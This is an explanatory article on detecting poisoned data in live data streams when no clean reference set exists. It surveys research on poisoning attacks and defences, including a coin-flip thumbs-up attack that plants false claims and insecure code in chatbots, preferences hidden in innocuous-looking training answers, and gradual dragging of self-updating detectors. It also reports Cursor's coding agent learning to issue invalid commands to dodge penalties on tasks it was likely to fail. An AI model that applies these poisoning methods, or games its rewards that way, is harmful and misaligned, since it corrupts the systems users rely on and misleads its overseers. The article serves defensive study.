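# Detecting poisoned data in a live stream when no clean reference data exist

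## What poisoning a live data stream means

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone supplies or alters some of the data that a system learns from or looks things up in, so that the system behaves worse or behaves as the attacker wishes. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary as an attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) dates the first examples to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. In the 2008 work, Nelson and colleagues interfered with a filter's training until it removed legitimate mail from its owner's inbox. They assumed that the attacker can control some of the filter's training data, and called this the contamination assumption.

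Much of the research since then assumes a finished dataset that somebody can inspect before training starts. Many systems instead learn from a stream, in which data keep arriving, such as sensor readings, spam reports or users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. The operator of such a system has to accept, reject or hold each item before seeing the later ones.

### Fifty phones on a road

Live traffic maps are a familiar case. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) explains that phones with location switched on send Google their speed, and Google combines the reports of thousands of phones into a picture of the traffic.

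In a simplified example, 1,000 phones each report the speed on one stretch of road every round. Honest reports average 50 km/h, with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. An attacker who wants the road to look congested controls 50 of the phones. If all 50 report 0, the mean becomes (950 × 50 + 50 × 0) / 1,000 = 47.5, a fall of 2.5 km/h. More generally, if the attacker's phones all report a speed *a*, the mean falls by ε(50 − *a*), where ε is the attacker's share of the reports, here 0.05.

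A driver would hardly notice a shift of 2.5 km/h, but it is statistically large, because the mean of so many honest reports varies by only about 0.3 km/h from one round to the next when road conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the mean can move much further without any attacker. A shower of rain, for example, could lower it by 2.5 km/h.

The example is an instance of the contamination model, in which each arriving item comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from the attacker with probability ε, the contamination rate. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, apply this model to streams in which some users send poisoned feedback, and they identify it as a special case of a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced. They restrict the attacker to a set of permitted values, which represents input limits or the attacker's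 wish not to look like an outlier. Without such limits, one phone could move the traffic server's mean by any amount. If the server accepts only speeds from 0 to 130 km/h, fifty phones can lower the mean by at most 2.5 km/h or raise it by at most 4.

Bose and colleagues keep the honest distribution fixed. A road needs a looser version, in which the honest distribution Pₜ and the attacker's distribution Qₜ both carry a time index:

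(1 − ε)Pₜ + εQₜ

The operator sees draws from this blend and never sees Pₜ alone.

The model also doesn't specify who sends the poison. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker controls a fixed fraction ε of the sensors for the whole run, as in the fifty phones example. The same sources then send false data repeatedly, which leaves a history. If each item is instead poisoned at random, regardless of who sent it, a source's past behaviour doesn't help identify poisoned items.

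ε also doesn't describe the timing or shape of an attack. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) therefore describes the attacker by the number of training tasks poisoned, the size of the change allowed in each, and whether the change shifts the average or only adds scatter. In the road example, fifty phones reporting 0 shift the average, while twenty-five reporting 0 and twenty-five reporting 100 leave it at exactly 50 but widen the spread.

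### What a stream takes away from the defender

A batch defence examines a complete, fixed dataset before training, often in several passes. It can compare January's items with June's, discard any that look wrong and start again. Learning from a stream is much more constrained. *Big Data Stream Mining*, a chapter from the makers of the stream-learning toolkit MOA, lists the requirements: the learner must inspect each item at most once, spend limited time and memory on it, have an answer ready at any moment, and adapt as the data change. By the time June's data make a January item look suspicious, that item has already changed the model, and the operator may no longer have the item.

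Kane and colleagues study how much accuracy is lost by deciding early in a simple setting. Sensors report for T rounds, and after each round the algorithm must commit to an estimate of that round's mean. Without an attacker, this is hardly more difficult than waiting until the end, since averaging each round's reports suffices. With an attacker it is harder, because the established estimators whose error does not grow with the amount of data per sensor need each sensor's whole record at once. Their algorithm still keeps the total error within a modest factor, about log T, of what the best offline methods achieve. This result requires the same sensors to report from the first round to the last, which is not true of cars, since they leave the road.

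Late or missing labels make poisoning harder to detect. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" or "fraud", and a trustworthy label could expose a false one. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) sorts the waiting time for labels into immediate, delayed and infinite. Textbook experiments usually assume that labels arrive immediately. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that in practice a bank may confirm a fraudulent payment only weeks later, and a lender learns only whether the applicants it accepted repay. An attacker who inserts false labels today may therefore have weeks before the true ones arrive. When a model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, a poisoned model can also keep evidence of its errors from appearing. For example,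 a bank that blocks an honest payment as fraud never finds out that the payment was honest. The traffic map has no true labels unless somebody installs a speed sensor by the road.

### Attackers who watch

A static attacker chooses all the poison in advance, while an adaptive attacker chooses each new item after seeing how the system responded to earlier ones. Live streams make adaptive attacks easier because the system keeps updating in public. For example, an attacker who has sent fifty false reports to a public map can open the map to see their effect.

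Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how such an attacker could proceed. Theirs knows the learner's update rule, its starting model and every item so far, but no future item. At each step the attacker does the following:

1. estimate the honest distribution from the items seen up to now;
2. simulate a stretch of future data and plan a sequence of poisoned items against it;
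3. submit only the first item of the plan, observe the new state of the model, and plan again.

Control engineers call this model predictive control and use it to run chemical plants. An attacker who can't see future data does less well than one who can, but Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the honest data come from a fixed, finite set of possible items, the worst-case bound on this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observed items. The attacker therefore benefits from observing more data, at least while the distribution of honest data stays the same. If it drifts, the attacker's estimate becomes outdated too.

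Bose and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the model's internal parameters after every update. Few real attackers could do this, and they concede that the assumption may look unrealistic. They make it because they want guarantees against the worst case and because a determined outsider can infer hidden parameters from a model's answers.

Attackers also differ in when they want the damage to occur. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes a "semi-online" goal, where only the model at the end of the stream matters, from a "fully-online" goal, where the harm accumulates over every version of the model. The semi-online goal fits a chatbot trained on a month of ratings and then released. The fully-online goal fits the traffic map, where a false jam lasting ten minutes may be all the attacker needs.

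### Flagging an item, flagging a contributor, noticing an attack

"Detecting poison" can mean any of these, and success at one does not imply success at another. Suppose the fifty phones report a less conspicuous value, 40 instead of 0.

Individual poisoned reports are nearly impossible to spot. If honest speeds follow a bell curve, about 150 of the 950 honest phones also report 40 km/h or less, so a rule that rejects such reports discards three honest ones for every poisoned one. Poisoned phones are easier to detect from their averages over many rounds. Over 25 rounds, an honest phone's average should stay within a few km/h of 50, and an average of 40 is five standard deviations out. This works only if honest readings vary independently from round to round, and a lorry driver's do not. The attack as a whole lowers the mean across all phones by 0.5 km/h, which is hard to detect in one round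 but unmistakable over 25 if the operator knows what the honest mean should have been that morning. Even then, the operator knows only that something is wrong, not which phones to ignore.

The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A 1% false positive rate on items loses nine or ten honest reports a round, which does no harm. The same rate on contributors could permanently exclude nine or ten honest drivers. If a system-wide alarm has a 1% false positive rate and there is one round a minute, it will go off wrongly about fourteen times a day, and the staff will soon switch it off.

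Kane and colleagues describe the first two tasks as outlier detection and building trust in a source. An experiment on real security data illustrates the third. In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) used records from 247 computers, each of which sent a central server a day's count of which programs had launched which others. The server pooled the counts and rated unusual pairings as suspicious. Acting as one corrupt computer, the researchers tried to make one suspicious pairing look more ordinary by adding 9,047 launches, spread over some 600 other rare pairings, to that computer's report. The suspicious pairing's rating dropped from 50 to 30.

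The first attack left little evidence for any of the three kinds of detection. The added launches paired common programs, with a count of about fifteen for each pairing. The contributor did not stand out by volume, since the average computer reported about 91,000 launches and one honest machine reported 5.6 million. The distribution of scores looked almost the same before and after, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that ordinary concept drift, a real change in the honest data over time, could explain the small difference. Their second attack needed 345,466 launches and distorted the scores far more. They judge that an operator who monitored the system's thresholds at each retraining would catch it.

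Watching a model's error rate is not a safe substitute. Prati and de Faria show that common measures of accuracy can change just because the mix of cases has, for instance when more spam arrives, even though the model is as good as before.

### Streams that people have attacked, or could

The best-known case, and one of the least clear, is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay's website had promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within a day Tay was posting racist abuse. In Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. But, as PCWorld noted, Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people suspected the command "repeat after me", which made Tay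 repeat a phrase and perhaps also learn from it. If Tay only repeated phrases, nobody poisoned any training data, so the case is weaker evidence of poisoning than its fame suggests.

The Gmail case is much clearer. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), writing at Google, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge quantities of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not give the effect on the filter, so it is unclear whether the attacks succeeded. He recommends, among other remedies, limiting how many examples any one user can contribute and keeping a "golden dataset", effectively a clean reference set, that a new version must classify correctly before launch.

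Chatbot ratings give attackers a newer way to poison a model. Companies adjust their models using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, who cannot write the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that a "wag" is an African animal or that no such species exists. The attacker gives a thumbs-up whenever the model produces the false statement. The attack uses a coin flip because this training shifts a model most when it is about equally likely to give either answer.

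Hillel and colleagues tested only the coin-flip prompt on GPT-5, a commercial model, where it produced the attacker's version 43% of the time. They tested the poisoned training in the laboratory, on small open models. With 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them poisoned, the main model's rate of choosing the false claim in a two-option test rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to the prompt. Free-form answers were harder to corrupt. With similar amounts of poisoned data, the model reverted to answers from its earlier training, and even 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to instill, and 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the planted flaw after the standard amount of poisoning.

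Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on their share, which fits poorly with the contamination model. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, an ε of about 1%, still gave a 73% success rate, against 34% with no poison. The researchers suspect that honest ratings mostly concern other matters and so do not cancel the poison. On the road, every honest phone measures the same thing the attacker lies about, but hardly any honest user rates an answer about wags, so the attacker's share of the ratings on that subject is close to 100%, whatever ε is overall.

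Some products now learn from their users within hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Training rewards the model when the programmer accepts a suggestion and penalizes it when they reject one. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so each cycle spans at least 25 million requests, far more than staff could read. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours.

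The Cursor engineers write about noisy data and a model that games its rewards, not about malicious users, but one of their mishaps is still instructive. At first they discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

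Before each Composer release, they also run the new version through a set of coding tests and look for significant regressions. These tests catch a model that has become worse at coding, but they can miss a poisoned one. In the experiments of Hillel and colleagues, scores on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed while the model learned the planted claims, which a tester would have found only by asking about wags.

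## How batch defences use a clean reference set

A common defence is to compare new data with data known to be clean, such as the "golden dataset" that Bursztein recommended for Gmail. The traffic map's operator could do this by driving a few of its own cars along the road and distrusting phones that report very different speeds. Most published defences of this kind are batch defences for images or text, and their designers usually assume that a clean reference set is available.

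### What the defender takes as known

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) groups data-filtering defences by what the defender already knows. Some rely on the labels being correct. Deep k-NN, for example, finds the training examples most similar to a given one and flags that example if its label differs from the most common label among them. This method is suited to clean-label attacks, which slightly alter the content of examples but leave their labels correct. It helps little with spam reports, where attackers falsify the labels themselves.

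Other defences use no reference set and look for statistically unusual items. They tend to discard a lot of clean data. In one test by Han and colleagues, a defence called EPIC discarded about 20,000 of 50,000 training images but caught fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned ones. Stream filters that need no reference set face the same problem.

The remaining defences need clean reference sets of between 100 and 10,000 examples. A detector that examines the frequency patterns in images needs 100, as does MW-Net, a training method that gives doubtful examples less weight. Three defences against backdoors (MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU) need 1,000. De-Pois assumes that 20% of the training data has been verified, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. When only 0.5% has been verified, or 250 images, its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7.

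### Three uses for clean data

A document filter called DRS makes it easy to see where the clean data enter. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested it on collections of documents that a chatbot searches before it answers, into which an attacker can insert false ones. The filter works as follows:

1. Collect clean documents, in this test the 50 best matches for each of 20 practice questions, and convert each into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content.
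2. Using half of these documents, find the directions in this 384-dimensional space along which clean documents hardly vary.
3. Score any document by how far it departs from the clean ones along those directions.
4. Score the other half of the clean documents and put the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of clean documents should exceed it.
5. Reject every new document that scores above the threshold.

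Clean data define what counts as normal in step 2 and set the threshold in step 4. The operator also needs clean documents that were not used in either step, to measure how many clean documents the filter wrongly rejects. When Kumar and Sahaym made this check, the false positive rate averaged 10.3% over four collections instead of the intended 1%, ranging from 3.5% for medical documents to 15.4% for general-knowledge ones. The documents in the check came from different questions than those used to set the threshold, which may be enough to explain the gap. Two other filters had false positive rates at or below the intended ones, so the error is not inevitable, but an operator can't rule it out without the check. Of 21 published evaluations of defences for document collections, 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use.

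To save clean data, the published procedure for DRS sets the threshold on the same documents that defined the directions. Those documents fit the directions unusually well, so they score lower than new clean documents would. The threshold is therefore too low, and the filter rejects more new clean documents than intended.

Too few documents can be even worse. Kumar and Sahaym first fitted DRS on 199 clean documents. So few points can't vary in all 384 dimensions, so the sample is constant along at least 185 directions, and almost any new document departs from it along some of them. This fault and an error in computing the threshold made the filter reject 94.5% of clean medical documents. After the correction it rejected 3.5% of them, but it missed 70% of the poisoned ones.

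Poison in the clean set does different harm in each of the three places the set is used. In step 2, poisoned documents add variation along the directions the attacker uses, so the filter no longer treats those directions as informative. In step 4, a handful of poisoned documents can set the threshold too high. If the second half contains 500 documents, only five lie above the 99th percentile, so six high-scoring poisoned documents raise the threshold to the level of the poison. In the final check, poisoned documents mistaken for clean ones make a working filter look too strict, and the operator may loosen it in response.

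*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) proposes BaDLoss, a defence for images that uses clean data only to define what is normal. BaDLoss trains a model on the whole dataset for 30 passes and records how the model's error on each image changes from pass to pass. It then compares each record with those of the 50 most similar images among 250 known to be clean, and discards the 40% of images whose records differ most.

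That 40% is uncalibrated. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images in the main test were poisoned, so the method also removed more than a third of the clean images. Still, with several attacks in the data at once, the average attack succeeded 8% of the time, against 64% for the other defences tested. An image collection can often spare a third of its clean items, but the operator of a stream can't make thirty passes over data before deciding whether to accept them.

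### A few poisoned items in the reference set

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) took five defences that rely on a clean reference set, added some poisoned items to the set and measured each defence again.

| Defence and its task | Poisoned items in the reference set | Measure | No defence, or guessing | Clean reference set | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% |
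| MNTD: tell poisoned models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | Ranking quality (AUC) | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor from a model | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor from a model | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net: train well despite false labels | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% |

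AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned case above a random clean one, so 50% is guessing.

A single poisoned image in the reference set made the frequency detector useless. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse add a trigger to some of the reference images, keep the correct labels, and retrain the model on them so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the false label. If the set also contains poisoned images, the model relearns the link from them. Zeng and colleagues think less poison is enough to weaken I-BAU than Neural Cleanse because I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, which the poisoned ones outweigh more easily.

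In their abstract they write that the defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat this claim for all five defences. The table supports the claim only for I-BAU. The frequency detector and MNTD failed when exactly 1% of the set was poisoned, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. MW-Net's reference set was as contaminated as the training data, in which 20% of the labels were false, but the method still beat having no defence by 12 percentage points. The table includes only one level of contamination for each defence, so it's unclear where the decline begins.

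It is hard to keep contamination below even 1% if the reference set comes from the stream itself. If 1% of the stream is poisoned and the operator picks 100 items at random, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the frequency detector would receive at least one poisoned image 63% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 items would contain ten poisoned ones on average. The chance that it contains none is roughly 1 in 23,000, and the chance that it contains eight or more, the number that defeated I-BAU, is about 78%. In the earlier road example, where the attacker controls 5% of the phones, a random sample of 100 reports would be entirely genuine less than 1% of the time.

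### What human inspectors miss

An operator could have people check the reference set. Zeng and colleagues tried this with 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and gave each set to three people, who judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned examples when the attack changed only labels, and about 89% when it changed both labels and images. When it changed only images, they caught less than 14%, compared with about 10% for guessing. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

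These figures give a rough estimate of how clean an inspected set would be. Of 1,000 images with 100 poisoned, the inspectors would approve about 818 clean ones. If the attack swapped labels, they would also approve about eight poisoned images, leaving a set with 1% poison, the level at which the frequency detector failed. If the attack was clean-label, they would approve 86 poisoned images, and the set would be 9.5% poisoned, barely below the original 10%.

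CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. People may do better with larger images, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question open. Many streams give a person even less to inspect. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a report of 40 km/h whether the phone really moved at that speed.

### Sifting a clean subset out of poisoned data

Software did poorly too. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods by using each to pick the 1,000 least suspicious images from a poisoned dataset. Many of the selections contained more poison than a random sample would have. Against one attack, one method picked only poisoned images for the class the attacker had targeted.

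Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained only on clean data predicts poisoned data badly. It therefore looks for a way of splitting the dataset in two so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Formally, for a dataset D it seeks the part B that maximises

Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over every item z in D but outside B,

where θ(B) is the model trained on B and L is its prediction error. B must contain at least a share 1 − ε of the data, with ε an upper limit on the share of poison. If the idea is right, the poison ends up outside B.

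There are too many possible splits to try them all, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one side. A small second network sets the weights from the main model's prediction errors, and Meta-Sift trains the two networks in turn. It repeats the process from five random starts, scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and averages the results. The images with the highest average weight in each class form the clean subset.

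In tests on four image collections with up to twelve attacks, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected contained no poison. This held on CIFAR-10 even when 40% of the data were poisoned. With the selected images as their reference set, the defences worked about as well as with a set known to be clean. Against one backdoor, for instance, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate to 10.65% with the selected images, compared with 96.55% with a random sample of the poisoned data.

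The selection has to stay small. On pictures of traffic signs, precision held for selections of up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the collection, for the attacks that were hardest to separate. The method also depends on poisoned images being a minority. When half the collection was poisoned, about 12% to 32% of the images it selected were poisoned, depending on the attack.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two ways an informed attacker could disguise the poison, and neither got a single poisoned image into the selected 1,000. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the disguise made some of the attacks less effective. One attack's success rate fell from 100% to less than 10%, and only one of the three attacks tested stayed almost as strong.

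Being sure that some items are clean is also easier than finding the poisoned ones. When Han and colleagues reversed Meta-Sift's ranking and discarded the 1,000 images at the bottom, they removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on average. Meta-Sift was not designed to remove poisoned items, but a filter for incoming data would need to do so.

A more basic obstacle for streams is that Meta-Sift needs the complete dataset before it can judge any item. Each item's weight depends on a model trained on all the other items, and the final selection ranks each item against the others in its class. An operator could store each day's data and sift them that evening, if decisions can wait that long. But the poison would then have to be a minority in every class of that day's data, which is a much stronger condition than being a minority over a year.

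### Twenty clean examples and two poisoned ones

Han and colleagues reduce the reference set to a size that an expert could examine thoroughly. Their method, also called SAGE, uses 22 verified examples by default on CIFAR-10, of which 20 are clean (two from each class) and two are poisoned.

Because so few examples can't train a classifier, SAGE uses a network already trained on a different image collection, which places similar images close together. It scores each new image by averaging the labels of the verified examples, 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean, with more weight on the examples most similar to the new image. It discards the image if the score reaches 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 examples, two of which are poisoned, scores 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, an image must be so much closer to the poisoned examples that each of them gets, on average, at least ten times the weight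 of a clean one.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks that make the model misclassify one chosen image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed between 1.5% and 2% of the dataset. Between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. Most of the attacks succeeded at least 75% of the time without SAGE, and all of them succeeded at most 5% of the time with it. SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Four backdoor attacks worked on 90% to 94% of images without a defence and on 13% to 46% with SAGE.

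The clean examples have to cover every kind of honest data. SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, instead of a few hundred, when its clean examples were drawn at random without regard to class. In a stream, similar errors are likely whenever concept drift makes the set out of date, because a new kind of honest item would have no verified example near it.

The two poisoned examples that SAGE needs would be hard to find by visual inspection. In the experiments, 1% of the images were poisoned. Inspectors who catch 14% of clean-label poison, like those whom Zeng and colleagues recruited, would need to look through about 1,400 images to find two. They would also wrongly reject about 130 clean images and could not tell which two of their rejections were actually poisoned. SAGE therefore depends on stronger evidence, such as a forensic investigation after an attack is discovered. It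 could be very useful in that situation, because investigators often end up with a few confirmed cases that most defences cannot use.

Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the twenty "clean" examples is poisoned or if attackers adapt. They expect that an attacker could make the poisoned items less alike, so that two confirmed cases reveal little about the rest, though each item might then do less damage.

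### Comparing a clean model with a suspect one

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that backdoor poisoning of classifiers is detectable. Its Conformal Separability Test needs a known-clean dataset, a suspect dataset, and a model trained on each.

For an item *x* and a possible label *y*, the test uses each model to compute a p-value, the share of examples that fit their own labels no better than *x* fits *y*. Labels with a p-value above a chosen level α count as plausible under that model. The test flags the item if the two models have no plausible label in common.

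Suppose an attacker has caused the suspect model to classify any military jet with a small coloured patch as an airliner. Given such a picture, the clean model might assign "military jet" a p-value of 0.6 and "airliner" 0.01, while the suspect model might assign the reverse. At α = 0.05 their plausible sets don't overlap, so the test flags the picture.

For honest data, each model's set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. If the two datasets are independent, both sets contain it with probability at least (1 − α)², so false alarms occur at most 9.75% of the time when α is 0.05. This guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the items is equally likely. A stream that drifts over time is not exchangeable.

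The other half of the proof, that the test catches every effective attack, depends heavily on the definition of "effective". Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an item if the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned model rules out every other label. Almost by definition, then, the sets of labels the two models leave possible can't overlap. The proof doesn't cover an attack that only makes the model somewhat more likely to give the wrong answer, nor one that lowers the average speed on a road by 2.5 km/h.

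In experiments, the test performed better than its guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, it missed 1.4% of poisoned items and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones at α = 0.05. It was much weaker with very little poison. At the lowest rate tested, 0.002%, it missed 48% of poisoned items, and the backdoor still worked 69% of the time.

In these experiments, the clean reference set was the entire training set before the researchers poisoned it. Hardly any stream operators have such a set. Esfandiari and colleagues say they know of no lower bound on how much clean data detection requires. They suggest that, with further assumptions about the data, some kinds of poison might be detectable without any clean data, and that other kinds might provably require some. No one has established which attacks fall into each group.

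### Poison that passes a clean reference set

Some attacks succeed even when the defender has a perfect reference set. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to favour some person, country or religion while briefly answering ordinary questions. They then removed every answer in which the preference was noticeable. The remaining answers, such as a one-line definition of a technical term, looked harmless, but other models trained on them still picked up the preference.

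One filter used an ideal reference, a clean version of the same dataset written by the same model without the instructions. It compared word frequencies in the two versions to find unusual answers, and flagged between 4.3% and 5.4% of the poisoned ones. A filter that used an ordinary public dataset as its reference flagged between 4.1% and 5.1% of the poisoned answers and 3.6% of clean answers, so the ideal reference hardly helped. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on the data favouring Ronald Reagan that remained after filtering with the ideal reference, it named Reagan as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 80% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead. The attack survived eleven data-level defences, including a language model given an exact description of the attack.

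Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on actual examples of the poison. It sorted answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned with different preferences, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped one of the four attacks. The clean and poisoned answers therefore differ, but too slightly to classify any single answer reliably. Comparing thousands of answers at once might still reveal that something is wrong.

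The threat to streams is smaller than these results suggest, because the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers and the attack's strength depended on the share of poison in the data. In Hillel and colleagues' attack on chatbot ratings, by contrast, the number of poisoned ratings mattered most. An outsider who supplies 1% of a stream would probably achieve little with Phantom Transfer, but a company that buys all its training answers from one supplier should worry about it. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoned answers.

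A filter can also rank poisoned documents as more suspicious than genuine ones and still miss most of them at its threshold. Kumar and Sahaym trained a scorer for retrieved documents on clean and poisoned examples. At first it caught every poisoned medical document, but those documents were much shorter than the genuine ones. When the researchers lengthened them with meaningless filler, the scorer still generally ranked them as more suspicious than genuine ones, with an AUC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at the threshold in use.

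The two results are compatible because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If clean documents score around 0.01 and poisoned ones around 0.99, a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the poisoned documents' scores then drop to 0.10, they still rank above the clean ones, but they all fall below the threshold and go undetected.

Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have reversed much of the loss, though the scorer would still have missed 32% of the lengthened documents. The experiment was small, with 40 test questions per collection. Kumar and Sahaym do not recommend the scorer as a defence, and they also built an attacker who got nearly 98% of poisoned documents past it. An operator with plenty of clean documents can choose such a threshold at any time, but can't tell from them that the poison has changed, because their scores would have looked the same before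 and after the attack.

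## Attacks that exploit the order of arrival

Shuffling a dataset makes little difference to most batch defences. Meta-Sift or SAGE, for example, would give much the same results on CIFAR-10 with the images in any order, because each image's score depends on the other images in the collection and not on when they arrived. Order matters in a stream because the system compares each item with a baseline shaped by earlier items, and because the harm an item does depends on the state of the model when it arrives. An attacker can exploit both with items that would look ordinary in a shuffled dataset.

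Suppose the reported speeds on one road fall steadily from 60 km/h to 40 over a day, while another road reports the same speeds in a jumbled order. A defence that ignores order can't tell the two apart, but a filter that keeps resetting itself to the latest average would follow only the steady decline.

### Dragging a baseline that updates itself

Operators let their baselines update so that concept drift doesn't make them out of date. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move such a baseline. Their detector, a simple kind used to spot attacks on web servers, has a centre and a fixed radius. It accepts any item within that radius of the centre, moves the centre slightly towards each accepted item, and rejects everything else. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular item outside the radius can submit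 items just inside the edge, on the side nearest the target. Each one pulls the centre towards the target, so the detector will then accept items slightly closer to it.

The speed of this displacement, D, measured in radii, depends on the detector's memory. If the centre is the average of everything the detector has ever accepted, each new item counts for less than the one before. Starting from n clean items, i poisoned ones can then achieve at most

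D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

With 1,000 clean items, an attacker needs about 1,700 poisoned ones to move the centre by one radius and about 147,000 to move it by five. Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006 that the number needed grows exponentially with the distance. This is reassuring, but a detector with such a long memory hardly adapts to real change.

If each accepted item instead has a fixed weight of 1/n, as though the detector remembered only n items, then D = i/n, and a displacement of five radii takes only 5,000 poisoned items. Dropping the oldest stored item or a random one gives a similar result. Dropping the stored item most similar to the new one preserves variety, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned items, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions.

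These figures assume that every item arriving during the attack is poisoned. Honest items pull the centre back. If the attacker's share is ε, the expected displacement after the next item is

D + [ε − (1 − ε)D]/n.

The further the centre moves, the harder the honest items pull it back, until their pull balances the attacker's push at a displacement of D = ε/(1 − ε) radii, where ε is the attacker's share of the traffic. The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. It is about 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the traffic and 0.25 radii for one with 20%.

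This bound requires a detector that starts from clean data, honest data whose distribution stays the same, and a radius wide enough to include every honest item at the start. It also requires the detector to go on accepting all honest items, which becomes unrealistic once the centre has moved and honest items on the far side fall outside. Every honest item rejected is one fewer pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to an earlier, safe state. Provided the honest data are also symmetric along the direction of the attack, the bound becomes

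[ε + α(1 − ε)] / [(1 − ε)(1 − α)],

which is 0.058 radii when ε is 5% and α is 0.5%.

A test of the theory used web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute, with 20 known exploits as the items an attacker might want accepted. According to the theory, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulations of two exploits matched the predictions. For the exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%. For the one with a threshold of 5.5%, it succeeded with 6% but failed with 4.5%. The thresholds are this low because even the most distant exploit lay only 0.18 radii beyond the detector's boundary.

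The safeguard again requires clean data. The experiment measured the false positive rate on 500 requests known to be honest. An operator without such a set can count the items the detector rejects but cannot tell how many of them are honest.

### Fifty phones at the edge of the filter

In the traffic map example, the server again receives speeds from 950 honest phones and the attacker's 50, and the honest speeds follow a bell curve around 50 km/h. In each round, the server now discards reports more than *c* km/h from the previous round's filtered mean and averages the rest to get the new one. The attacker can read the current mean off the map and always reports a speed exactly *c* km/h below it.

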